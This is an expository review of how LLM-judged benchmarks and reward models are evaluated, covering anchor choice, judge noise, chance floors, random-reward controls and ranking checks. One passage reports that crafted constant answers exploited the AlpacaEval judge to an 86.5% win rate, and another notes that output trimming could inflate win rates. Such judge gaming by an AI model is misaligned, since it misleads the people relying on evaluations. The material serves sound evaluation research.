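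|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% share with either anchor, but too few to detect a 55% share even with the most informative anchor in the study. The estimates of how many prompts are needed to compare close models are probably too low, because informativeness is averaged over all pairs of models, and two similar models presumably get the same verdict more often than two very different ones. An analyst who recorded only whether each model beat o3 would need at least 3,500 prompts to detect a 55% share, because at most 17% of the comparisons would be informative.

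The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for how far apart the two verdicts are, needs somewhat less data. In a simulation with average informativeness of 54%, it needed 930 prompts for the 55% case, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

Extra prompts helped most anchors but were not enough for o3. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average anchor needed about 600 prompts to agree with people as closely as the all-pairs method did. The ranking that used o3 as the anchor was still far behind at 750 prompts.

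### Different verdicts can be noise

Informativeness counts every difference between two verdicts, including random ones. Any anchor would appear about 50% informative with a judge that chose between two verdicts at random, and 80% informative with one that chose among all five. The measure is useful only if the judge's verdicts are reasonably repeatable.

Yorke tested how repeatable the verdicts are by running the same comparison several times. GPT-4.1 judged stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini against those of the o3-mini anchor on the 500 hard prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. From one run to another, the verdict changed among win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts, even though the setup was the same. Two entries with identical answers would therefore have received different verdicts on about a fifth of the prompts.

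Most of the changes occurred where the answers were closely matched. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with a clear winner. This is a drawback of mid-level anchors, which produce more close comparisons. They still seem better than extreme anchors, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel when averaged over hundreds of prompts, whereas a prompt on which every model clearly loses doesn't help distinguish the models, however many times one runs it.

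The cancellation was good enough for comparing two models but not for ranking models on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score moved by about a point between runs, yet its rank among 28 models went from 11th to 7th and back.

The judge's instructions can also affect how many verdicts differ. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. These figures come from one pair of models, chosen because they were nearly equal, so most other pairs would probably show fewer changes.

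### The anchor's effect and the judge's

Developers usually choose the judge more carefully than the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the effects of both choices in a summary table, which gives each judge's Kendall correlation with the human ranking.

| Judge | All pairs | Best anchor | Worst anchor | Gap between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
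| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

With all pairs, the correlations for the best and worst judges differed by 0.514 − 0.333 = 0.181. The paper gives this as 1.81, which is impossible for two correlations between 0 and 1. For every judge, the gap between the best and worst anchors was at least that large.

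These figures do not match the anchor-by-anchor results. With DeepSeek as judge, those results show correlations with people from 0.324 with o3 as anchor to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B, a gap of 0.257 instead of 0.191. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge and o3 as anchor, the correlation with the all-pairs ranking is 0.662, but the summary table lists 0.766 as that judge's lowest. The study describes two ways of turning verdicts into a ranking, win rates and the Bradley-Terry model, and the tables may use different ones. The anchor has a substantial effect in both sets of results.

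It is doubtful that the choice of anchor matters more than the choice of judge. The study compared the extremes of 22 anchors with the extremes of only five judges, and a larger group tends to have more extreme members. Standard deviations, which are a fairer comparison, are between 0.04 and 0.07 across anchors, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges. Switching to a worse judge can also have a much larger effect than these five suggest. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judge on the first version of Arena-Hard, their measure of agreement with Chatbot Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%.

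### Several anchors

Using more than one anchor can reduce the risk of a bad one. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared each model with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B on 1,024 requests from real users. A clear win scored 100, a slight win 50 and a tie 0, with matching negative scores for losses. The final score was the average over the three anchors.

Their leaderboard shows how each anchor changes the visible gap between two models:

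| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as anchor | Claude 3 Haiku as anchor | Llama-2-70B as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 5.9 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet | 11.2 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B | 9.4 | 17.8 | 24.0 |

The weakest anchor gave the largest gap between the two weak Gemma models, and the strongest anchor gave the smallest. For the other two pairs, Haiku, which ranked 20th of the 40 models, gave the largest gap. The anchor sometimes changed the order as well. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored above Gemini 1.5 Flash with Llama-2-70B as the anchor, but below it with either of the other two anchors.

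Averaging the three anchors brought little benefit over using the middle one, Haiku. Across 14 models and without length correction, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts was 0.982 with Haiku alone, 0.978 with the average, and 0.965 with each of the other two anchors. With so few models, swapping one more pair of neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 0.982 to 0.978. Averaging did protect against choosing one of the poorer anchors, but it required about three times as many comparisons as a single anchor.

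Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the same idea by adding anchors in random order. With one random anchor, the correlation with DeepSeek's all-pairs ranking averaged 0.92, and it rose towards 1 as they added more. With the strongest model as the single anchor, the correlation was only 0.82. Replacing that model with a typical one therefore achieved more than half of the possible improvement without any extra comparisons.

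*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a weak, a medium and a strong anchor and calculates a separate score for each instead of averaging them. Separate scores distinguish a model that reliably beats weak opponents from one that sometimes beats strong ones, a difference that an average can hide.

### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside anchor where possible. To test whether a new training method improves on an old one, researchers can compare the two directly. With three models, comparing every pair takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With more models, researchers may still need only a few particular comparisons rather than a complete ranking.

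For a full leaderboard, the paper advises using existing rankings to rule out the strongest and weakest models, testing the remaining candidates on a small sample, and publishing the chosen anchor's informativeness. The sample can be very small. With 10 prompts and at least three models, estimates of informativeness correlated with the full results at 0.86 or higher, and the best and worst models were always among the three least informative anchors.

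"Mediocre" here means close in ability to the models under test. A leaderboard of only the best models needs a much stronger anchor than one that includes small open models, and any anchor becomes less suitable as models improve. So o3-mini, which did so well among the 22 models in this study, is probably too weak for the leading models of late 2026. But replacing it would make new scores incomparable with old ones, as happened with AlpacaEval. Old anchors remain in use. *JudgeArena* (2026), a package for running such benchmarks, still supplies stored answers from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as an anchor.

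The method also assumes that preferences are roughly transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate this on individual prompts but expect the violations to average out over hundreds of prompts. The high correlations between single-anchor and all-pairs rankings support this for most of their anchors. The correlations do not show that the judge prefers better answers. If a judge always chose the longer answer, an anchor with medium-length answers would be highly informative, but only about how long the other models' answers were.

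## Constant answers, coin flips and random rewards as floors

A benchmark can separate models reliably even if its judge responds only to length. A floor, the score of something that cannot be doing the task, can expose such faults. If the floor is higher than it should be, the evaluation rewards something besides quality. If a real system scores no higher than the floor, the evaluation is no evidence that the system can do the task. The machine-versus-random test for dialogue evaluators used random replies as a floor, and later researchers have used constant answers, coin flips, predictors that never read the output, and random rewards.

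### Constant answers

A simple baseline is to give the same answer to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, this baseline should lose nearly every time. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that plain constant answers won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, but constant answers crafted to exploit the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

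The constant answer's low win rate limits how often the judge can have been guessing. If a judge guesses on a share g of the prompts and rejects the constant answer on the rest, the constant answer wins g/2 of its comparisons. A win rate below 1% therefore puts g below 2%. But these comparisons are very easy, and the judge may guess far more often between two competent answers. When Yorke repeated comparisons between two closely matched models, the verdict changed on about a fifth of the prompts.

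The high figure shows that the low one held only for the texts tried. A judge is unreliable if it lets a constant answer win, but rejecting plain noise shows only that it can reject that noise.

### Coin flips and the number of choices

A coin flip picks the better of two outputs 50% of the time, and a random pick among four is right 25% of the time. Two widely used tests of reward models differ in this way. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has one chosen answer and one rejected answer, while most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one chosen answer and three rejected ones. *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

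Part of this drop comes from the format. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer in 90% of pairs, so its odds are 9 to 1. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several outputs, the chance of picking each output is proportional to e raised to its score. With three rejected answers, each as hard as before, the reward model would pick the right one with probability 9 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75%, a loss of 15 points. A reward model that was right on 80% of pairs would fall 23 points to 57%. The loss would be smaller if errors on the three rejected answers tended to occur together. Malik and colleagues set out to collect more challenging data, but we can't tell from the 20-point drop alone how much harder the rejected answers are.

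The sources of the answers also differ. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of RewardBench's pairs came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with hand-checked labels. Others came from a set of adversarial examples, from correct and buggy versions of programs, and from requests that a model should or should not refuse. A reward model can sometimes sort ordinary chat answers by recognising the stronger model's style, but that doesn't help it find a bug. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts written by people and, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), answers from several language models.

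Changing the source of the answers can even reverse which of two judges does better. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared their company's judge with a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They gave each judge 100 labelled examples for calibration and measured the squared error of its probabilities. The reward model had a lower error than their judge on RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214) but a higher one on the PPE set (0.217 against 0.184), where the question was whether a single answer from a language model was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the reward model did better on tests that resembled its training data.

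A score well above the floor also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE as a rival benchmark, found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse policies. For RewardBench 2, however, Malik and colleagues report a high correlation between scores and performance in later use.

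### Judges of safety research

On a small benchmark, a guesser can score well above or below the floor by chance. The last column of the table gives the range that would contain about 95% of guessers' scores if the items were independent and equally weighted.

| Benchmark | Items | Average score from guessing | Range for 95% of guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | 48.2–51.8% |
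| RewardBench 2, one right answer in four | 1,763 choices | 25% | 23.0–27.0% |
| TASTE | 92 pairs | 50% | 39.8–60.2% |

The last of these benchmarks, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored at least two points apart.

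Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs (95% interval 50% to 70%, with 92 independent pairs), and the lowest score was about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77% (interval about 68% to 86%, from 85 pairs).

Fable 5's overall score is therefore right at the edge of what guessing can produce, and it is the best of many. If 19 models each flipped a coin for every pair, the luckiest would get at least 55 of the 92 right about half the time. (Baig and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over two versions of the prompt, which makes such luck somewhat less likely.)

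Breaking down the score gives better evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it was right about 51 times (69%). A guesser would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. The same figures imply that it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that an overall score near the floor can combine real skill on some pairs with a consistent mistake on others.

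On 92 pairs, a score is significantly worse than guessing only if it is 39% or lower (at most 36 correct). The lowest of the 19 scores, about 41%, therefore does not show that the model did worse than a coin flip.

A score near 50% also does not show that a model has no skill. A model that is right 60% of the time would score outside the guessing range on only about half of 92-pair tests. Raising that share to 80% would take about 194 independent pairs. All these calculations overstate the test's precision because they treat the 92 pairs as independent, when the pairs use only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. If the overlap made the 92 pairs equivalent to only 46 independent ones, the guessing range would widen to between 36% and 64%.

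The human figure is uncertain too. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people, one for each proposal. The figure is 83% when limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs qualify. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

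The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the low scores may reflect the limits of quick judgments from a short text more than models' ability to judge research.

Open-ended tasks have no natural chance level, so benchmark designers have to construct one. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, includes a deliberately weak submission for every task, which any serious attempt should beat. Its upper reference is the best attempt by at least two human experts using the same coding model and the same time and compute limits.

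### Predictors that never read the output

A coin flip is too low a floor when some answers are more common than others. If 60% of replies have the same rating, a program that always gives that rating is right 60% of the time. On a benchmark of generated images, one reward model matched the labels slightly less often than it would have by always giving the more common label.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes two predictors of this kind. Its five judges rate one output on one criterion at a time instead of comparing two outputs. Two of them, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted rating and write no explanation. The other three are inexpensive general-purpose language models.

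For HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the baseline gives a constant rating. For LFQA, a set of long answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the baseline rating depends only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. The table gives the percentage of ratings that exactly match the human label. Each decision model appears twice because Rao and Callison-Burch tested it both ways, having it pick a rating and having it average over the scale.

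| Judge | HelpSteer2 | LFQA |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, picking a rating | 48.6 | 68.7 |
| Jev, averaging over the scale | 44.4 | 69.7 |
| Decider, picking a rating | 63.1 | 69.5 |
| Decider, averaging over the scale | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8 | 65.0 |
| Baseline that does not read the output | 60.0 | 68.1 |

On HelpSteer2, only one version of Decider beat the constant-answer baseline. On LFQA, no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that of a predictor that used only the source.

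Exact matching understates how well the judges did on HelpSteer2. Suppose people rate five replies 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. A judge that rates them 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 has the order right but matches none of the ratings, while a program that always answers 4 matches 60%. Something similar may have happened here, because on six of the study's seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones, and any constant scores 0 on it. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the language models averaged 0.31, and Decider and the same language models averaged 0.35. The judges' ratings therefore reflected some of what people cared about, even though most judges matched fewer labels than the constant did.

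The LFQA result is harder to dismiss. The judges' accuracy doesn't show whether they recognised ChatGPT's style or read each answer carefully, since either could produce the same score. The benchmarks of generated video had the same problem. Comparing the judges' ratings with people's separately for ChatGPT's answers and for Reddit users' answers would help, because all the answers in each comparison would then come from the same source. The human ratings were also noisy. A single rater matched the rounded average of the others only 55.4% of the time, although that target differs slightly from the label used for the judges.

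Agreement among judges also has a floor, which is the rate expected if they made their errors independently. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the language models agreed with one another at 0.66, about twice as closely as they agreed with people. Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the errors Jev made most confidently across all nine of their sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with a floor of 50.3%. A majority vote among these judges would therefore confirm most of these errors.

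A program that gives every answer the same probability can get a perfect score on some measures. Expected calibration error, for example, compares a judge's stated probabilities with how often it is right. If 40% of answers are correct, a program that gives every answer a 40% chance has an error of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore chose between judges using squared error instead, which also rewards a judge for giving correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

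### Random rewards

A policy that improves after training on a judge's scores might have improved with any reward. Repeating the training with a reward that contains no information tests this. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved after reinforcement learning with random rewards. They needed this control because their own policy was Qwen3-1.7B.

They trained the policy on 5,584 competition mathematics problems with four different rewards and kept everything else the same. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

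advantage of answer i = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the eight answers. The floor was a coin flip that gave each answer 0 or 1. Under this reward, right and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so the policy can learn nothing about mathematics from it. The intended ceiling was the answer key, which gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones.

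Two judges that had no access to the answer key were between them. Both used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. One took its estimate from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, as an ordinary prompted judge does. The other was a decision model, with an added component trained to produce such probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged each judge's estimates over the two orders of the options and calibrated them on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models.

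They tested the results against known answers, with four attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and 16 at each of 60 harder AIME competition problems.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Gain on MATH500 | Gain on AIME | Average answer length on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – | – | 837 tokens |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 0.65 points | 0.1 points | 863 tokens |
| Prompted judge | 75.5% | 3.35 points | 1.2 points | 856 tokens |
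| Decision model | 76.8% | 4.65 points | 3.3 points | 1,056 tokens |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 points | 3.4 points | 1,049 tokens |

The coin flip's gain on MATH500 was well within the margin of error. Subtracting it leaves 4.0 points for the decision model and 4.1 for the answer key, so the decision model achieved nearly all the improvement available from a perfect check of the final answer. The prompted judge achieved about two thirds of it. However, the ranking of the two judges is uncertain because the 95% interval for their difference is −0.5 to 3.1 points.

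After training with the decision model, the policy solved 31 MATH500 problems that it had failed on all four attempts before. The policy trained on coin flips solved 25 such problems, so the 31 are weak evidence of considerable new ability. With only four attempts per problem, many near misses turn into successes by luck. The difference lies in the problems the policy could solve before training but not after, which numbered 15 with the decision model and 22 with the coin flip.

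A single random run is not a very reliable floor. The policy trained on coin flips gained 2.6 points on the harder MATH500 problems and lost 1.5 on the easier ones, but another series of flips might have given different results. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained each policy only once, so their intervals reflect variation between problems but not between training runs. Even testing one trained policy a second time changed its score from 74.85% to 73.90%.

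Comparison with a coin flip also can't show whether a gain came from a reward that is consistent but irrelevant. In the experiments with web pages, a policy gained 13.1 points on mathematics from an untrained reward model. Such a model can't judge mathematics, but unlike a coin it gives similar texts similar scores, so it can steadily push a policy towards a format or style that happens to help. The decision model may have favoured length in this way, since the policy's answers grew by about a quarter. However, using the answer key as the reward lengthened them just as much, which suggests that longer reasoning helped. The prompted judge raised accuracy by more than three points with almost no change in length, so length cannot account for the whole effect.

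In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The decision model's reward now also gave partial credit for how far an answer got before its first error. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for the answer key. They did not include a run with random rewards this time. If one had gained 0.65 points, as in the first experiment, about a third of the decision model's improvement would not have come from its judgments.

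They did use a random control when testing whether the decision model could find the first error in a solution. They took 800 failed answers and had the untrained policy retry each one four times from just before the step that the decision model had marked as wrong and four times from just after it. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time without the marked step and 6.9% with it. Any extra step from a failed answer might make recovery harder, so they also ran the test with steps picked at random. The success rates were 9.1% without the random step and 9.7% with it, which is no real difference. For steps marked by the prompted judge, success fell from 10.6% to 6.1%.

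## Pairwise scores checked against tasks with known answers

A judge can score well above chance and still rank models in the wrong order. Tasks with known answers allow a direct check of the ranking, because a model's accuracy doesn't depend on which model it is compared with. Researchers can hide the answers from the judge, rank the models by its verdicts and compare that ranking with the one by accuracy.

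### Rankings by preference and by accuracy

Remeli and Hardt (*Correct Looks Better*, ICML 2026) ran this check on five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects. For MMLU-Pro, they removed the answer options and had 12 models write out answers to 492 questions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b then compared the answers in pairs and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn about 30,000 of these verdicts into a ranking. The accuracy ranking came from the original multiple-choice version.

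| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 66 | 4 (6.0%) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 351 | 26 (7.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 78 | 6 (7.7%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 45 | 4 (8.9%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 55 | 11 (20.0%) |

The Kendall correlation on MMLU-Pro is 0.88. Remeli and Hardt kept only models at least one point of accuracy apart.

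Some of this success follows from arithmetic. Suppose that the judge picks the right answer with probability c when exactly one of the two is right, and otherwise flips a coin. If a_A and a_B are the models' accuracies, the share of questions that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right is a_A − a_B. Model A's win rate is therefore

W = 0.5 + (c − 0.5) × (a_A − a_B)

Given enough questions, any judge with c above 0.5 ranks the models in order of accuracy. A poor judge with c = 0.6 shrinks a ten-point lead in accuracy to a one-point lead in win rate, but the more accurate model still comes out ahead. Under the formula, models with accuracies of 90% and 80% get the same win rates as models with 20% and 10%, so a ranking can't show that every model in it is bad at the task.

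On SimpleQA, the judge gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself, fewer than any model it ranked. Its pairwise verdicts put 11 of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 21 when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong. Three of four weak judges did better with pairs, but OpenAI's o3, which answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, did slightly better marking single answers. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two methods were close. In other experiments, reported in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov found that absolute scores gave more reliable overall rankings, though they could underrate strong models that made rare but serious errors.

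### When both answers are right, or both wrong

In almost 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The formula assumes the judge picks at random in these cases, but a real judge may rely on style. If it preferred A's style in 60% of them, A's win rate would rise by 5.8 points. With c = 0.9, that would cancel B's 14.5-point lead in accuracy.

Style distorted the rankings much less. Remeli and Hardt added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for length, headers, bold text and lists, and for answers from the judge's own model family. Correcting for these biases modestly improved agreement with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and hardly changed the other rankings. Even when they used only comparisons between answers that did not differ in correctness, the average Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. So the other cues the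 judge used must also have been related to accuracy.

One such cue was echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Remeli and Hardt added echo to answers in 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard and had o3 judge them. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding echo to answer A lowered A's chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to answer B raised A's chance to 81%. When only one answer was right, echo had no clear effect.

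Echo helped the ranking because less accurate answers contained more of it. A developer could remove the echo by cutting off each output after the final answer, which would raise the model's win rate without making any more answers correct. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win comparisons.

### Older models as references on solved benchmarks

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, accuracy no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests whether a judge can still identify the more capable model by comparing how each one solved the same problem. The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, with benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, AIME, SWE-bench and CyBench.

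The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. To assess eight new models, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They counted a problem as solved if the three strongest references all got it right, and gave the judge only correct solutions to up to 100 such problems. From the remaining, harder problems, they computed the ability score θ that the judge's verdicts were meant to predict. They put these scores on one scale using item response theory, which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of problems together.

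The judge saw two correct solutions in both orders and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. If a model wins w of n comparisons with a reference, the smoothed log odds are

ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Comparisons between references, whose abilities are known, show how much the log odds change for each unit of ability. With k for this sensitivity, the estimate for the new model is

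θ_new = θ_ref + ℓ / k

If a model wins 80 of 100 comparisons with a reference whose ability is 0.5, the log odds are 1.35. If k is also 1.35, the model's estimated ability is 1.5. A weighted average then combines the estimates from all references and benchmarks with the references' mean ability. The references' results on harder problems fix the scale, whereas the zero is arbitrary in an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking.

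The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, mostly open models whose reasoning was visible. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions. In absolute scoring, the judge rated one solution at a time from 1 to 10. The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the references.

| Domain | Baseline | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
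| Maths | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

An error of 0.26 means a typical prediction missed by about half a unit, while the early-2026 models spanned about one unit in coding, from about 0.9 to 1.9. In a test that also accounted for each method's uncertainty, the improvement over the baseline was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or maths.

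The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores that new models are usually better than old ones. A harder baseline, based on the study's ability estimates from all problems, is to guess the true average coding ability of each period's models for every model in that period, although nobody knows that average in advance. For the eight early-2026 models, this would have given an error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging. For late 2025, it would have given about 0.62, against 0.17 for pairwise judging. The judge may therefore have recognised that the early-2026 models were a better generation without distinguishing them well from one another.

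### Changing the judge and the references

From the three strongest references, the researchers normally chose as judge the one that best predicted the other references' abilities. When they tried all three, the error on a task changed by a median of 0.30. That is larger than the method's average error, so the choice of judge can matter a good deal for an individual prediction. The researchers still call the method robust to the choice of judge, because pairwise judging beat the baseline by a median of 1.09. Averaging three judges usually made little difference.

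The choice of references mattered more. Removing the strongest references hurt predictions more than removing the weakest, and predictions were worse with older references. For early-2026 models in science, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. As with Arena-Hard's anchors, references close to the tested models worked best. The judges normally came from the reference group too, so weaker judges may explain some of the increase in error.

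A recent reference can also be unsuitable. In early 2025, models that reason at length before answering replaced much of the previous generation. Pairwise judging underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, giving an error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older type. The error was still 3.37 when the reasoning was hidden from the judge. The relationship between a solution's appearance and the model's ability had changed, and checks against the older references could not detect this.

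Predictions also became less accurate when a problem counted as solved only if every reference and every new model solved it. Overall, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. In coding it rose only from 7% to 19%, but in science it rose from 33% to 118%, perhaps because science solutions are often short and offer less to compare.

### Rising standards, steady rankings

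Unlike an answer key, people's idea of a good answer may change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.8 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers separated changes in the voters from changes in the models by using the 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, such as dated versions and models with published parameters.

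They assume that a voter has a threshold r, the quality that an answer must reach to be acceptable. With q_A and q_B for the quality of the answers as the voter sees them, the voter

rejects both if max(q_A, q_B) < r, and otherwise prefers the better one

If the answers are worth 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second answer and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though both voters agree that the second answer is better.

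The data fit this account. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 points a month overall and 1.91 in 2024. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with a monthly trend of 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). That share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by up to 9.4 points, but there were few votes on these pairs that year.

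The same voters became stricter by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who votes does not explain the rise. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote. Controlling for the language, content, length and difficulty of the prompts lowered the overall trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But the log contains no text, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways that these controls missed. The votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold or noticed more flaws.

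Chen and colleagues scaled the models' ratings so that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gets exactly 1000. It would get 1000 whether voters found nearly all its answers acceptable or rejected half of them. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Stricter voters can narrow the gaps between ratings, because this method counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, but the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%. Its overall score drops from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from 82 Elo points to 65, but the order stays the same. In the real data, ratings calculated without ties correlated with the main ratings at 0.999.

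Tracking how often voters reject an unchanged model's answers can help a platform measure the shift. For 18 unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include the model in question. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

### Correcting a cheap judge with trusted labels

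A small set of trusted labels can correct a cheap judge's win rate. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, describes a method for this. The judge compares models A and B on many prompts and produces a signal Z for each, either a direct preference or the difference between two separate scores. On a smaller set of prompts, a trusted source also supplies a label Y, which is 1 if A's answer is better, 0 if B's is better and one half for a tie. The labelled set shows what each signal is worth:

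m(z) = E[Y | Z = z]

The estimated win rate is the average of m(Z) over the larger set of prompts. In this invented example, the judge compares the models on 1,000 prompts and on 200 others that experts also label.

| Judge's choice | Share of the 1,000 prompts | Labelled prompts | Experts preferred A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 140 | 91 (65%) |
| B | 30% | 60 | 15 (25%) |

The judge alone gives A a win rate of 70%. The corrected figure is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 53%, so most of A's lead came from the judge's errors.

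The correction also widens the 95% margin from 2.8 points to 6.5. The uncorrected figure is wrong despite its narrow margin, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which Sood builds on, reports that such uncorrected intervals contained the true value in 0% of its tests. The 200 expert labels alone would also give 53%, with a margin of 6.9 points, so the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts add very little here.

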